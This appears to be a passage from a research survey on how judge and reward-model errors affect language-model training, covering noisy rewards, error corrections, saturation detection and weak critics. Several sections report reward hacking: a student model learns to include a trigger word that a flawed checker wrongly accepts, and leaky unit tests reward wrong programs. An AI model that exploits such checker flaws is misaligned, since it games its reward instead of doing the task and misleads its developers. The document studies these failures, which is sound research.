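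Good results with Qwen models on mathematics may not show how good a judge needs to be, because at least one of these models can improve without any information from its judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same 500 problems from random rewards, and 29.1 from true ones. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, so it had probably seen many of them before. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen.

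### Errors that depend on the response

The equation also assumes that errors are random. Systematic errors depend on whether the response is right and also on other features, such as its format or a particular word. A low initial rate of systematic error offers little protection. For example, a checker might be perfect except that it accepts every response containing a certain phrase. If 1% of wrong responses contain the phrase, J is 0.99. Those responses earn full reward, so they become more common. If all wrong responses come to contain the phrase, J falls to zero.

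Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Egashira and colleagues trained a student model on arithmetic problems. With a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the trigger "python", the student's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The student did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked how often the student initially used the trigger, multiplied by the advantage the trigger brought.

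A real judge's errors can do more harm than random flips at a similar rate. In programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, random flips on up to 15% of response groups left the student within 2 points of its result without flips. When a 4-billion-parameter model did the judging, the best reward levelled off at 0.704, against 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Yan and colleagues found that judges with 81% accuracy or less made a student worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 0.62, which would be ample for learning if the errors were random.

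Some systematic errors do not have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on the same 250 Python tasks with two sets of tests: the original ones, about three per task, and a stricter set of about a hundred per task. The main analysis was fixed before any data were collected. A 1.5-billion-parameter student received 8.37 points more reward with the original tests than with the stricter ones, and an audit found that nearly half of the suspect programs the original tests had accepted were wrong. But on new tasks, the student trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and the true gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones. The main runs lasted 400 steps and used small models, so the result may not hold for longer training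 or larger students.

A judge that shares the student's misconceptions is closer to what happens in self-judging. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers the student had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The students also became less likely than the untrained model to solve a problem within several attempts, which suggests that they were losing their rarer correct answers.

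### A good average with bad verdicts on hard prompts

The equation describes a single prompt, and J can differ between prompts, so a judge with a positive average J can still make the student worse on some of them. Suppose J is 0.6 on 80% of prompts and −0.2 on the other, harder 20%. The average is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the student learned each prompt separately, its accuracy would approach 100% on the easier prompts and zero on the hard ones. A student that started at 40% on the easier prompts and 20% on the hard ones would improve from 36% toward 80% overall, while losing its ability to solve the hard ones.

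In a real student model, every update changes weights that all prompts share, so training on one prompt affects the others. The easier prompts push in the right direction with a combined strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the hard ones push in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Leaving aside differences in σ and starting accuracy, the hard prompts improve if learning transfers from an easier prompt to a hard one at least a twelfth as strongly as it does between hard prompts. This condition seems easy to meet if all the problems use the same method, but it is hard to meet if the hard problems share a tempting mistake that doesn't arise in the easier ones, such as adding successive discounts together.

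Transfer from the easier prompts to the hard ones may also diminish over time. As the student masters the easier prompts, p(1 − p) approaches zero on them and they stop producing useful updates. The hard prompts continue to produce updates in the wrong direction, so accuracy on them could rise at first and fall later. Errors learned from the hard prompts can also transfer to the easier ones and reduce performance there.

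There is good evidence that error rates vary in this way, but less evidence that J falls below zero. In one set of measurements in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, a judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. Rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

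The comparison of test suites hints at how much these errors harm training. On the 47 held-out tasks where the original tests accepted wrong programs, the student trained with stricter tests scored 1.60 points higher, compared with 0.03 points higher on the other 81. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* treats this result as exploratory. Five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and the result did not replicate cleanly in two other model families.

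### Correcting for a judge's errors

If developers know a judge's error rates, they can build them into training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each score r with

(r − F) ÷ (T − F)

For the judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the corrected score is +1.4 for an acceptance and −0.6 for a rejection. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as with a perfect judge. The correction restores the size of the average signal but does not identify the wrong verdicts. The two corrected scores differ by 1/J, where J is the difference between the two acceptance rates (0.5 here). At J = 0.1 they differ by 10, so each wrong verdict distorts its update correspondingly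 more.

The forward correction needs only T. It gives accepted responses a weight of 1 − T and rejected ones a weight of −T, here +0.2 and −0.8. On average, right answers get a weight of 0 and wrong answers get −J, so training only pushes down wrong answers. These weights are the ordinary score of 0 or 1 minus T, so the correction in effect changes the baseline that GRPO compares each response with. Both the forward and backward corrections have to bypass GRPO's normalisation, which would completely cancel the backward one.

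Cai and colleagues tried the forward correction with a rule-based checker, using a small language model to recheck some of its rejections and estimate how many were mistaken. Across four students, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Using a language model directly as the judge gave worse results than the rule-based checker for all four students. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after training with the language model judge, even though no artificial noise was added to its judgments.

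In another test, the checker's errors depended on the format of the answer. It accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, so J was 0.75 or 0.35. It always gave the same response the same verdict. Although J was positive for every format, uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward and forward corrections reached 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively. The corrections don't identify which verdicts are wrong, so the verdicts must have contained enough information to learn from, and at least part of the damage came from how uncorrected GRPO used them.

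The forward correction failed on the wrong answer keys taken from the student's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a student can learn to trigger.

For DPO, the simplest corrections assume the same flip rate for all pairs. In the *CompassDPO* experiments, two such methods slowed the decline in quality, but the loss was still noticeable at higher flip rates. Luo and colleagues instead estimate a weight for each pair. A weight of 1 leaves the verdict as it is, a weight of ½ ignores it and a weight of 0 reverses it. The method first trains with ordinary DPO, then reduces the weight of verdicts that the resulting model strongly contradicts. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the flip rate grew. It also beat ordinary DPO on clean labels, perhaps because those labels contained errors or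 because the reweighting helped for another reason.

This approach relies on the first round of training to move the student toward the correct preferences. If a judge makes the same mistake throughout a topic, the student may learn the mistake first, and the method could then discount the correct verdicts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses errors that vary with content by using each pair's features to predict the probability that its label is flipped. Luo and colleagues point out that this recovers the true preferences only if the model of the flips is correct.

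Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can detect flipped verdicts when each pair has only one verdict. Suppose the method is given the true strength of every preference, and flipped and unflipped verdicts are equally likely. If response A should win 90% of the time, the best possible test for a flip is still wrong 10% of the time, and this error rate rises to 40% if A should win only 60% of the time. Cleaning can therefore remove blatant errors, but close comparisons need more verdicts or a better judge.

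### Why accuracy alone does not predict gains

Accuracy measures how often a judge puts two responses in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning speed also depends on reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score. The average covers the responses the student is likely to give, so variance depends on the student as well as the judge.

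A less accurate reward model can train a student model better if it gives the student's usual responses more widely spread scores. Policy-gradient training weights each response by how far its score lies from the average, so scores that are close together produce almost no update. Suppose a student gives a good response half the time and a fair one half the time. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1, for a variance of 0.16. Both rank the two correctly, but the second produces larger updates. The second may still be less accurate overall, because it misranks responses that this student almost never writes.

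Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 1,600, so the minimum time is about 12 times longer with the first model. They also prove that, for a simplified student that adjusts the probability of each complete response separately, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. This is possible because accuracy in that proof counts all pairs of responses equally, and very few of those pairs may involve responses the student is likely to give.

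GRPO removes part of the problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns scores of 0.51 and 0.49 into +1 and −1. But the division also magnifies any random noise in the scores. Razin and colleagues report that their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory for GRPO and other methods. In some cases, a reward model with higher variance produced better results than training on the ground truth.

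The proofs concern how quickly a student improves, so a low-variance judge need not lower the level the student eventually reaches. But they explain why ranking judges by accuracy can mislead anyone with a limited training budget. They also show that no single ranking suits every student, because a reward model that separates one student's responses widely may give another's nearly equal scores. Gupta and Joshi cite two practical examples. A trained checker was far more accurate than a common rule-based one, but it improved the student by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. A judge that scored responses against checklists trained better students than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on a standard benchmark.

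## How a judge decides that nothing is left to improve

Learning from a judge's scores stops when every response to a prompt gets the same score. If that score is the maximum, the judge has in effect decided that the student has nothing left to learn from the prompt. The scores alone don't show whether the student or the judge has reached its limit.

Saturation judgments take three forms in a self-improvement loop, and each can go wrong in two ways.

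| Judgment | Cost of a false finding of saturation | Cost of missing real saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for every response | The student gets no update, although its responses differ in quality | Arbitrary differences in score become full-sized updates |
| Stopping the revision of a response | A flawed response becomes a training target | Needless edits make the response longer or worse |
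| Retiring a criterion or task | The student stops practising something it hasn't mastered | Computation goes to responses that teach nothing |

Making a judge stricter leads to fewer false findings of saturation but more missed ones. Only a judge that discriminates better reduces both.

### Scores that pile up at the maximum

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, recorded how often a prompted judge gave full marks during training. Their method, TraceLift, trains a planner, a model that writes the reasoning for a problem. A second model, the executor, stays frozen. It reads the reasoning and writes a program, which then runs against unit tests. The planner's reward is

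reward = ½ × test result + ½ × quality score × uplift

Uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts. The quality score, from 0 to 1, comes from a reward model that Han and colleagues trained on groups containing one sound piece of reasoning and several with planted flaws, such as a missing edge case.

One experiment replaced this reward model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and gave it the same rubric. It awarded full marks to 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5%), with a mean score of 0.990. The reasoning was probably not that good, because the programs passed on only about half of the benchmark problems after training, although an executor can fail even when the reasoning is sound.

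If each response independently has a 95.5% chance of full marks, all eight responses in a group get full marks with probability 0.955⁸, or about 69%. The judge's scores in those groups don't distinguish one response from another. The true share of such groups depends on how the 27 lower scores cluster. If the 600 samples were divided into 75 groups of eight, anywhere from 48 (64%) to 71 (95%) of the groups could have full marks for every response.

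If the judge's score is the whole reward and the judge deducts marks from only one response in a group of eight, GRPO gives that response an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38, however small the deduction. A lenient judge makes few deductions, so the model learns only from those few, and a mistaken deduction affects training as much as a correct one.

The table shows the share of problems solved after training on code with Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The third column gives results for a planner whose only reward was the test result.

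| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Test results only (%) | With prompted judge (%) | With trained reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.90 | 70.12 | 67.07 | 72.56 |
| HumanEval+ | 60.37 | 61.59 | 62.20 | 64.02 |
| MBPP | 58.00 | 59.00 | 58.80 | 61.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.50 | 32.75 | 31.75 | 36.00 |
| All problems | 50.49 | 52.28 | 51.54 | 54.89 |

With the prompted judge, the student fell below its starting point only on HumanEval, a drop equal to three of the benchmark's 164 problems. A drop that small is weak evidence that training made the student worse. Overall, the student gained about one point with the prompted judge and 4.4 points with the trained reward model.

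Saturation explains why the prompted judge didn't help, but not why it did slightly worse than test results alone. If every quality score is 1, the reward reduces to the test result plus uplift. The success rate without reasoning is the same for every response to a problem, so within a group, uplift only measures again whether the program works. Training should then do about as well as with test results alone. The 0.7-point shortfall could come from the few lower scores, which Han and colleagues suspect were noisy, or from chance variation between runs.

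A judge that separates responses well is not necessarily more useful, because reasoning can meet a rubric without helping the executor write a working program. On held-out mathematics problems, the trained reward model ranked sound reasoning above reasoning with a planted flaw in 99.15% of pairs. But when Han and colleagues used its score on code without multiplying by uplift, the student solved 51.55% of all problems, the same as with the saturated judge. On HumanEval it solved only 65.85%.

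### Stopping the revision of a response

A loop that revises responses needs a rule for when to stop. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, to comment on an answer, revise it and compare the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the model prefers the revision, the next round starts from it. Otherwise the loop stops and keeps the earlier version. The loop runs for at most ten rounds. The two versions swap positions between comparisons to offset any preference for the one shown first. The final answers then serve as training data.

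When Cayir and colleagues removed the judge, the model kept revising and its answers grew longer without getting consistently better. The ninth revision beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. The fifth beat the second in 33% of comparisons without a judge and 81% with one, but this gap overstates the judge's contribution. With a judge, an answer reaches a fifth revision only if the judge has accepted all five, so the 81% comes from prompts that had unusual room for improvement. A fairer comparison is between the final outputs of the two procedures. GPT-4 preferred the output produced with a judge up to 72.5% of the time, and it did so more often as the procedure without a judge made more revisions.

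To test the judge's consistency, the researchers repeated each comparison ten times with the positions randomised. The judge always preferred the first revision to the original answer. Its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell to 80% within four revisions, and to about 50% when it compared the final answer with the revision it had rejected, so the decision to stop was close to random. Cayir and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking difference between versions, but agreement would also be 50% if one version contained an error the judge couldn't detect. Perfect agreement on the first revision doesn't prove that the judge was right either, because a judge that always favours longer answers is also consistent.

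Because the process ends at the first rejection, random errors tend to end it early. If four real improvements are available and the judge accepts each with 80% probability, it accepts all four only 41% of the time. Once no improvements remain, a judge that accepts half of all edits at random will accept one needless edit on average before it stops. A systematic error can keep the process going for longer. If the judge favours longer answers and accepts 90% of edits that only add words, it will accept about six of them on average within the limit of ten.

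A correct decision to stop doesn't necessarily mean the response is good. The judge compares an answer only with the proposed revision, so the process also stops when the model runs out of useful edits. If the model wrongly answers $52 to the jacket problem and the revision only adds dollar signs, the judge can correctly find no improvement and leave the wrong answer in the training data.

Llama 3.1 8B did better after fine-tuning on the revised answers than on the originals, with GPT-4 preferring its responses 61.6% of the time. Cayir and colleagues suggest using several judges near the end of the process, or switching to a different model. They did not compare stronger and weaker judges, so their results don't show whether a weaker judge would stop earlier or later than a stronger one.

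### Retiring a criterion that every response meets

With a rubric, the judge can make this decision separately for each criterion, because one criterion may stop separating good responses from bad while others still do. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student to write video scripts, a task with no answer key. For each request, the student writes eight scripts and a judge scores them on every criterion. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, it becomes eligible for replacement. A criterion stays if all eight score badly on it, since the student may not have learned to meet it yet.

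GPT-5.4 then compares the eight scripts and writes up to three new criteria about differences that the remaining rubric misses. The judge rescores the same scripts on the new criteria, and the new scores count in the current update. In one case, all eight scripts had full marks for including the elements the user requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script scored zero on it because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

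Replacing a criterion on which every script got full marks restored differences in score in 78.2% of 3,336 cases. In most of the others, every script also got full marks on the new criterion. Criteria that penalised a flaw in the current scripts worked better than criteria that rewarded a desirable quality. On a fixed evaluation scored out of 100, the student reached 75.80 with flaw-based criteria, 73.96 with quality-based criteria and 71.98 with an unchanging rubric. Human raters also preferred the scripts of the student trained on flaw-based criteria, by 38 pairs to 13, with nine undecided.

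These gains don't isolate the value of detecting saturation, because GPT-5.4 also added new information with every criterion it wrote. Tian and colleagues also adapted an earlier method that keeps the added criteria with the most varied scores, but a student trained with it reached only 70.37, below the result with a fixed rubric. Scores can vary because the judge is inconsistent, and selecting by variation doesn't separate this inconsistency from real differences in quality.

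The number of responses also affects how often a criterion wrongly appears exhausted. If a student meets a criterion 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, all the responses will meet it in 43% of groups of eight and 66% of groups of four. Tian and colleagues measured this error by drawing smaller samples from their groups of eight. A criterion looked exhausted in the sample but not in the full group in 13.2% of cases with four responses and 4.73% with six. The error is zero with eight only because the eight scores serve as the reference. If the judge missed a flaw in all eight responses, the criterion would still count as correctly retired.

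A later check suggests that the student could still improve on many retired criteria. At the end of the first pass through the data, the researchers generated eight new scripts for each of 939 requests. In 44% of replacement cases, at least one new script lost marks on a retired criterion. The replacement criteria separated the new scripts in 53% of cases, so they were only somewhat more informative than the retired ones. By the end of training, the figures were 34% and 43%. The average score on the retired criteria stayed above 94%, so the student had not forgotten them wholesale, but it often met an "exhausted" criterion usually rather than always.

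### Checking criteria against right answers

Where an answer key exists, a loop can test whether meeting a criterion goes with being right. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, applied such a test to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The student proposes criteria for good reasoning on a problem, and a separate frozen model decides which of the student's attempts meet each one. A criterion counts towards the reward only if it passes two tests:

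- Some attempts meet it and others don't.
- Across attempts, meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer.

The student also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass. A criterion that every attempt meets earns nothing, so the student has an incentive to write new ones as it improves.

Suppose four of eight attempts are right. A criterion met by three right attempts and one wrong one has a correlation of 0.5 and is kept. If two right attempts and two wrong ones meet it, the correlation is zero and the criterion is dropped. Unlike the rule in *RARE*, this protects training from a judge that picks out differences that are irrelevant to the answer. But when there are few attempts, a criterion can easily pass by chance. If four of the eight attempts meet a criterion at random, there is a 24% chance that at least three of them are right and the criterion passes.

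A correlation also doesn't show that meeting the criterion makes an answer right. For example, wrong attempts may be long because the student can't find a solution. A criterion that favors brevity would then pass the test, and the student would be rewarded for writing less. Rerunning the test on each new group of attempts limits the damage, because the criterion stops passing once the student's right and wrong answers are both brief.

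Sheng and colleagues report that their method generally outperformed training on final answers alone. However, it can't assess reasoning on a problem that the student always gets right, because no criterion can correlate with correctness when correctness doesn't vary.

### Training on questions already answered correctly

Many loops discard such problems as finished. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, tested whether a student could still learn from them. They sampled eight solutions per question from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, and kept only the questions with eight right answers. The solutions still differed in clarity, length and method, and the researchers ranked them in four ways:

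- The student compared every pair of its own solutions, and each solution's score was the share of comparisons it won.
- Qwen3-30B, a larger and instruction-tuned model, made the same comparisons.
- A confidence measure favoured solutions in which the student had been least uncertain about each successive word fragment.
- Random scores served as a control.

They then trained the student with DPO on the best and worst solution to each question, or with σ-RRHF, which trains the student to imitate the best solution and to make higher-ranked solutions more probable than lower-ranked ones. The arithmetic task was to add and subtract six to ten numbers of six to ten digits each. They trained one student on saturated questions of this kind and another on easier saturated questions, with at most six numbers of at most six digits each. They tested both on the same 200 harder sums. The table gives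 accuracy in single attempts.

| Ranking of solutions | Arithmetic, σ-RRHF (%) | Arithmetic, easier training questions, σ-RRHF (%) | GSM8K, DPO (%) | GSM8K, σ-RRHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student as judge | 21.16 | 18.75 | 69.34 | 55.43 |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | – | 19.69 | 75.52 | 70.29 |
| Student's confidence | 29.25 | 22.35 | 71.17 | 70.50 |
| Random | – | – | 67.74 | 64.57 |

Before training, the student scored 10.63% on the arithmetic test and 67.83% on GSM8K. Imitating correct solutions without ranking them raised arithmetic accuracy to 19.38% (14.62% with the easier questions), but GSM8K accuracy only to 68.10%. So on arithmetic, the student still had much to learn from questions with eight right answers out of eight. Ranking by confidence added almost ten points to the gain from imitation. On arithmetic, DPO did worse than imitation whether it used the student's judgments or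 its confidence.

Discarding saturated questions may still do little harm if harder ones are available. With σ-RRHF and the student as judge, training on questions the student got right at most a quarter of the time raised arithmetic accuracy to 39.75%, compared with 21.16% for training on saturated questions.

On GSM8K, the judge determined whether the student improved or got worse. The student's accuracy with σ-RRHF fell by 12.4 points when it trained on its own judgments. Since the test used known answers, this drop is direct evidence of training in the wrong direction. Random rankings lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, which gives an idea of the harm done by training on pure noise. The other 9.1 points of the drop reflect something worse than noise in the student's own judgments.

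The level of agreement between the judges suggests the cause. Hiss and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation between the student's rankings and those of the larger judge, Qwen3-30B, was 0.15 on arithmetic and −0.20 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the two agreed better than chance on only 27.9% of questions. Rankings by confidence were closer to Qwen3-30B's, with correlations of 0.44 on arithmetic and 0.56 on GSM8K.

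The same poor judgments did no harm under DPO, where accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Hiss and colleagues suggest that the judgments hurt σ-RRHF more because it learns the whole ranking, while DPO uses only the highest- and lowest-ranked solutions and limits how far the student moves from its starting model. During DPO training on its own judgments, the student barely learned to favour the preferred solutions, which would also explain why errors in the judgments had so little effect.

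Hiss and colleagues conclude that the quality of the scorer is the main bottleneck in learning from saturated questions. Their GSM8K results support this, since replacing the student's judgments with those of Qwen3-30B raised accuracy by 6.2 points with DPO and 14.9 with σ-RRHF. The arithmetic results fit less well, because the larger judge added less than one point and scoring by the student's confidence worked better than using either judge. Hiss and colleagues suggest that the student can reliably reproduce solutions it writes with confidence, so a solution's suitability for this student may matter as well as its quality.

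The instruction-tuned version of the same model barely improved on GSM8K, going from 84.32% to 84.44% with DPO on Qwen3-30B's judgments, while ranking by confidence lowered it to 82.13%. The base model may therefore have learned mainly habits that instruction tuning already provides. Treating these questions as finished would have been nearly right for the tuned model.

These experiments used an answer key to identify saturated questions and used the judges only to rank solutions. A direct test of judge capability would have several judges of different strength decide which questions are saturated for the same student, then continue training on the questions each judge marked as saturated. Any further gains, as scored by a gold judge, would show how much improvement is lost when a judge wrongly marks questions as saturated. The other experiments don't make this comparison either. Han and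 colleagues compared a prompted judge with one trained for the task, so the judges differed in more than capability, and Tian and colleagues used a single judge for all their scripts.

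## Why weaker judges give less useful corrections

To correct a student's response fully, a judge has to take four steps: notice that the response contains an error, locate the error, explain why it is wrong, and propose a repair. When a student answers $52 to the jacket problem, the judge has to notice that $52 is wrong, find the line that adds the two discounts together, explain that the second discount applies to the reduced price, and tell the student to take 10% off $60.

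### How failures build up

If a correction takes four steps, and a judge succeeds at each step 80% of the time once it has completed the earlier ones, it completes 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its corrections. A judge that succeeds 60% of the time at each step completes only 13%. The weaker judge is three quarters as reliable at each step, but it completes less than a third as many corrections. Real judges may complete more corrections than this calculation predicts, because a judge that understands a problem well enough to locate an error can often explain and repair it too.

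A judge may rank two answers correctly without being able to say what to change. For example, it may solve the problem by its own method and prefer the answer that matches its result. Even a judge that guesses will rank two answers correctly half the time, but a guess at what to change in a response is almost always wrong.

How much the missing steps matter depends on the student. If the weaker judge only reports that an answer such as $52 is wrong, and the student can then find and fix the mistake 80% of the time, together they correct 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of errors instead of 13%.

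Feedback can also spoil right answers, because a judge may report errors that aren't there. If p is the student's accuracy before revision, a the share of wrong answers that it fixes after feedback and b the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a − p × b

If a judge's feedback corrects 41% of wrong answers but makes 10% of right answers wrong, a student that starts at 40% accuracy gains about 21 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses about 5 because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that the feedback can make wrong.

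### Recognising a flaw and describing it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure the difference between recognising a flaw and describing it. The team, at OpenAI, trained five language models, each of which learned jointly to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary contained flaws, critique the summary, and revise it. Because the same model did all of this, its critiques could in principle draw on all the information available to it when it judged a summary.

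Saunders and colleagues compared models' abilities to generate answers, discriminate good answers from bad ones, and critique answers. A model that discriminates better than it generates can recognise flaws in its own answers, and selection uses this ability to pick the better ones. But if the model discriminates better than it critiques, it can recognise a flawed answer without being able to state the flaw.

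Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. On most tasks they were also better at critiquing their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize. OpenAI's summary of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), adds that larger models improved more at writing critiques than at writing summaries. But the models' ability to describe flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to detect them as size increased, so even the larger models may have been able to detect flaws that they left out of their critiques.

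Saunders and colleagues found that the gap between discriminating and critiquing varied by task. Critiquing lagged behind on summaries and on a logic task that asks for values satisfying a list of conditions. The gap on summaries was about the same at every model size. Critiquing was ahead on addition and on RACE, a reading comprehension test where the models wrote nearly perfect critiques but had more trouble knowing when an answer needed one.

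A judge can sometimes describe an error that it would not have noticed unprompted. This helps if something else, such as an answer key, has already shown that the answer is wrong. Otherwise, a judge that has to find a fault in every answer will also criticise the correct ones.

Large models improved their summaries using their own critiques. This worked better than revising without a critique, as long as the models picked a good critique from several. Small models gained nothing from either kind of revision. Because the same model wrote the critique and the revision, this doesn't show whether small models failed at critiquing or at revising.

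### Damaging critiques on purpose

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a video captioning experiment that varied the critiques but kept the student model the same. In the paper's workflow, a model drafts a detailed caption, a trained annotator writes a critique that says what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model revises the draft. The drafts, critiques and revisions then serve as training data for the student, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can process video. It learns to write captions, tell revised captions from drafts, and write critiques.

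Cen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to damage the human critiques in three ways:

- Inaccurate critiques contain a wrong point in place of a right one, or an invented fault if the draft was already correct.
- Incomplete critiques lack a necessary correction.
- Unconstructive critiques name the fault but not the fix. For example, the critique says that a man is not wearing white but leaves out that he is wearing black.

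The table shows how the student performed after training on each kind. The caption and critique scores measure how much the wording overlaps with reference texts. The middle column gives the share of pairs in which the student scored the revised caption above the draft; random guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques in the training data | Caption score | Revised caption ranked higher (%) | Critique score |
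|---|---|---|---|
| Human, after a second reviewer's check | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Human, before that check | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 |

Inaccurate critiques did the most harm, and critiques with missing fixes did the least. The student trained on inaccurate critiques wrote captions no better than those of a student trained on captions alone, which scored 12.0. Its ranking accuracy fell below chance but was still higher than the untrained model's 38.4%. The order of the three flaws is only suggestive, because inventing a fault and deleting a fix may not damage a critique equally.

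Gemini's own critiques worked about as well as the damaged human ones, even when Gemini could see the video. Style may explain part of the difference between Gemini's critiques and the undamaged human ones, since the reference captions and critiques came from the same annotation process as the human training data.

### A weak critic with a stronger student

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a weak model is more useful to a stronger student as a critic than as a source of labels. A label has to be right, but a critique only has to point the student in a useful direction, for instance by suggesting that it check a boundary case, and the student can then work out the rest.

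The first test involved no training. A strong model, Qwen3-8B, answered 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A weak model, Qwen3-1.7B, critiqued the answers, and the strong model revised them. On its own, the weak model solved 40.00% of the problems and the strong model 71.67%. With critiques, the strong model reached 75.00% at pass@1 (a single attempt at each problem).

That rise came from solving 45 problems instead of 43, so it is weak evidence. The researchers also measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer among k attempts, for larger values of k. Critiques made no difference on AIME with two or four attempts. With sixteen, they raised the result from 86.67% to 90.00%, again a difference of two problems.

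A second experiment tested how much critique quality matters. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, critiqued the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as those about length and format. Jin and colleagues paired each answer with its own critique, and also tried using one critique for all answers to a question. They either picked this shared critique at random or, where one existed, chose a critique that had turned a wrong answer right (the best) or a right answer wrong (the worst).

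| Critique | GPQA, 4 attempts (%) | GPQA, 16 attempts (%) | IFEval, 4 attempts (%) | IFEval, 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75 | 83.84 | 72.33 | 77.82 |
| Written for each answer | 77.27 | 90.40 | 84.64 | 90.76 |
| Best, shared | 80.30 | 92.42 | 85.98 | 90.94 |
| Random, shared | 72.22 | 87.37 | 83.01 | 88.54 |
| Worst, shared | 68.18 | 83.33 | 81.58 | 87.99 |

On GPQA with four attempts, the worst critiques lowered the score by 6.6 points compared with no critique, and random ones lowered it by 2.5. On IFEval, even the worst critiques raised the score by about ten points. Much of that gain may come from having a second try at the response, but the experiment had no condition in which the student revised without a critique.

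Some of the gain on GPQA with sixteen attempts may also be luck, because its questions are multiple choice and critiques can make the student switch between options. With a single attempt, critiques raised accuracy on GPQA by only 1.5 points, from 50.51% to 51.99%.

Revision also takes extra computation, because the strong model answers twice in each attempt. Eight attempts with critiques still scored higher than sixteen attempts without them on GPQA (86.36% versus 83.84%) and IFEval, but not on AIME (85.00% versus 86.67%).

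### Training on filtered critiques

To turn these gains into lasting ones, Jin and colleagues developed on-policy critique distillation, which repeats four operations:

1. The student writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model critiques each one.
2. The student revises each answer using its critique.
3. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness.
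4. The student trains to behave without the critique as it would with the critique in its prompt. At each word fragment of the original answer, training moves its probabilities towards those it assigns when it can see the critique.

The student never learns to imitate the weak model's own answers. But filtering requires a way to tell which revised answers are correct, and the weak critic can't provide one. The method therefore shows that weak critiques can help when a reliable check removes the harmful ones, which is an easier problem than learning from a weak critic alone.

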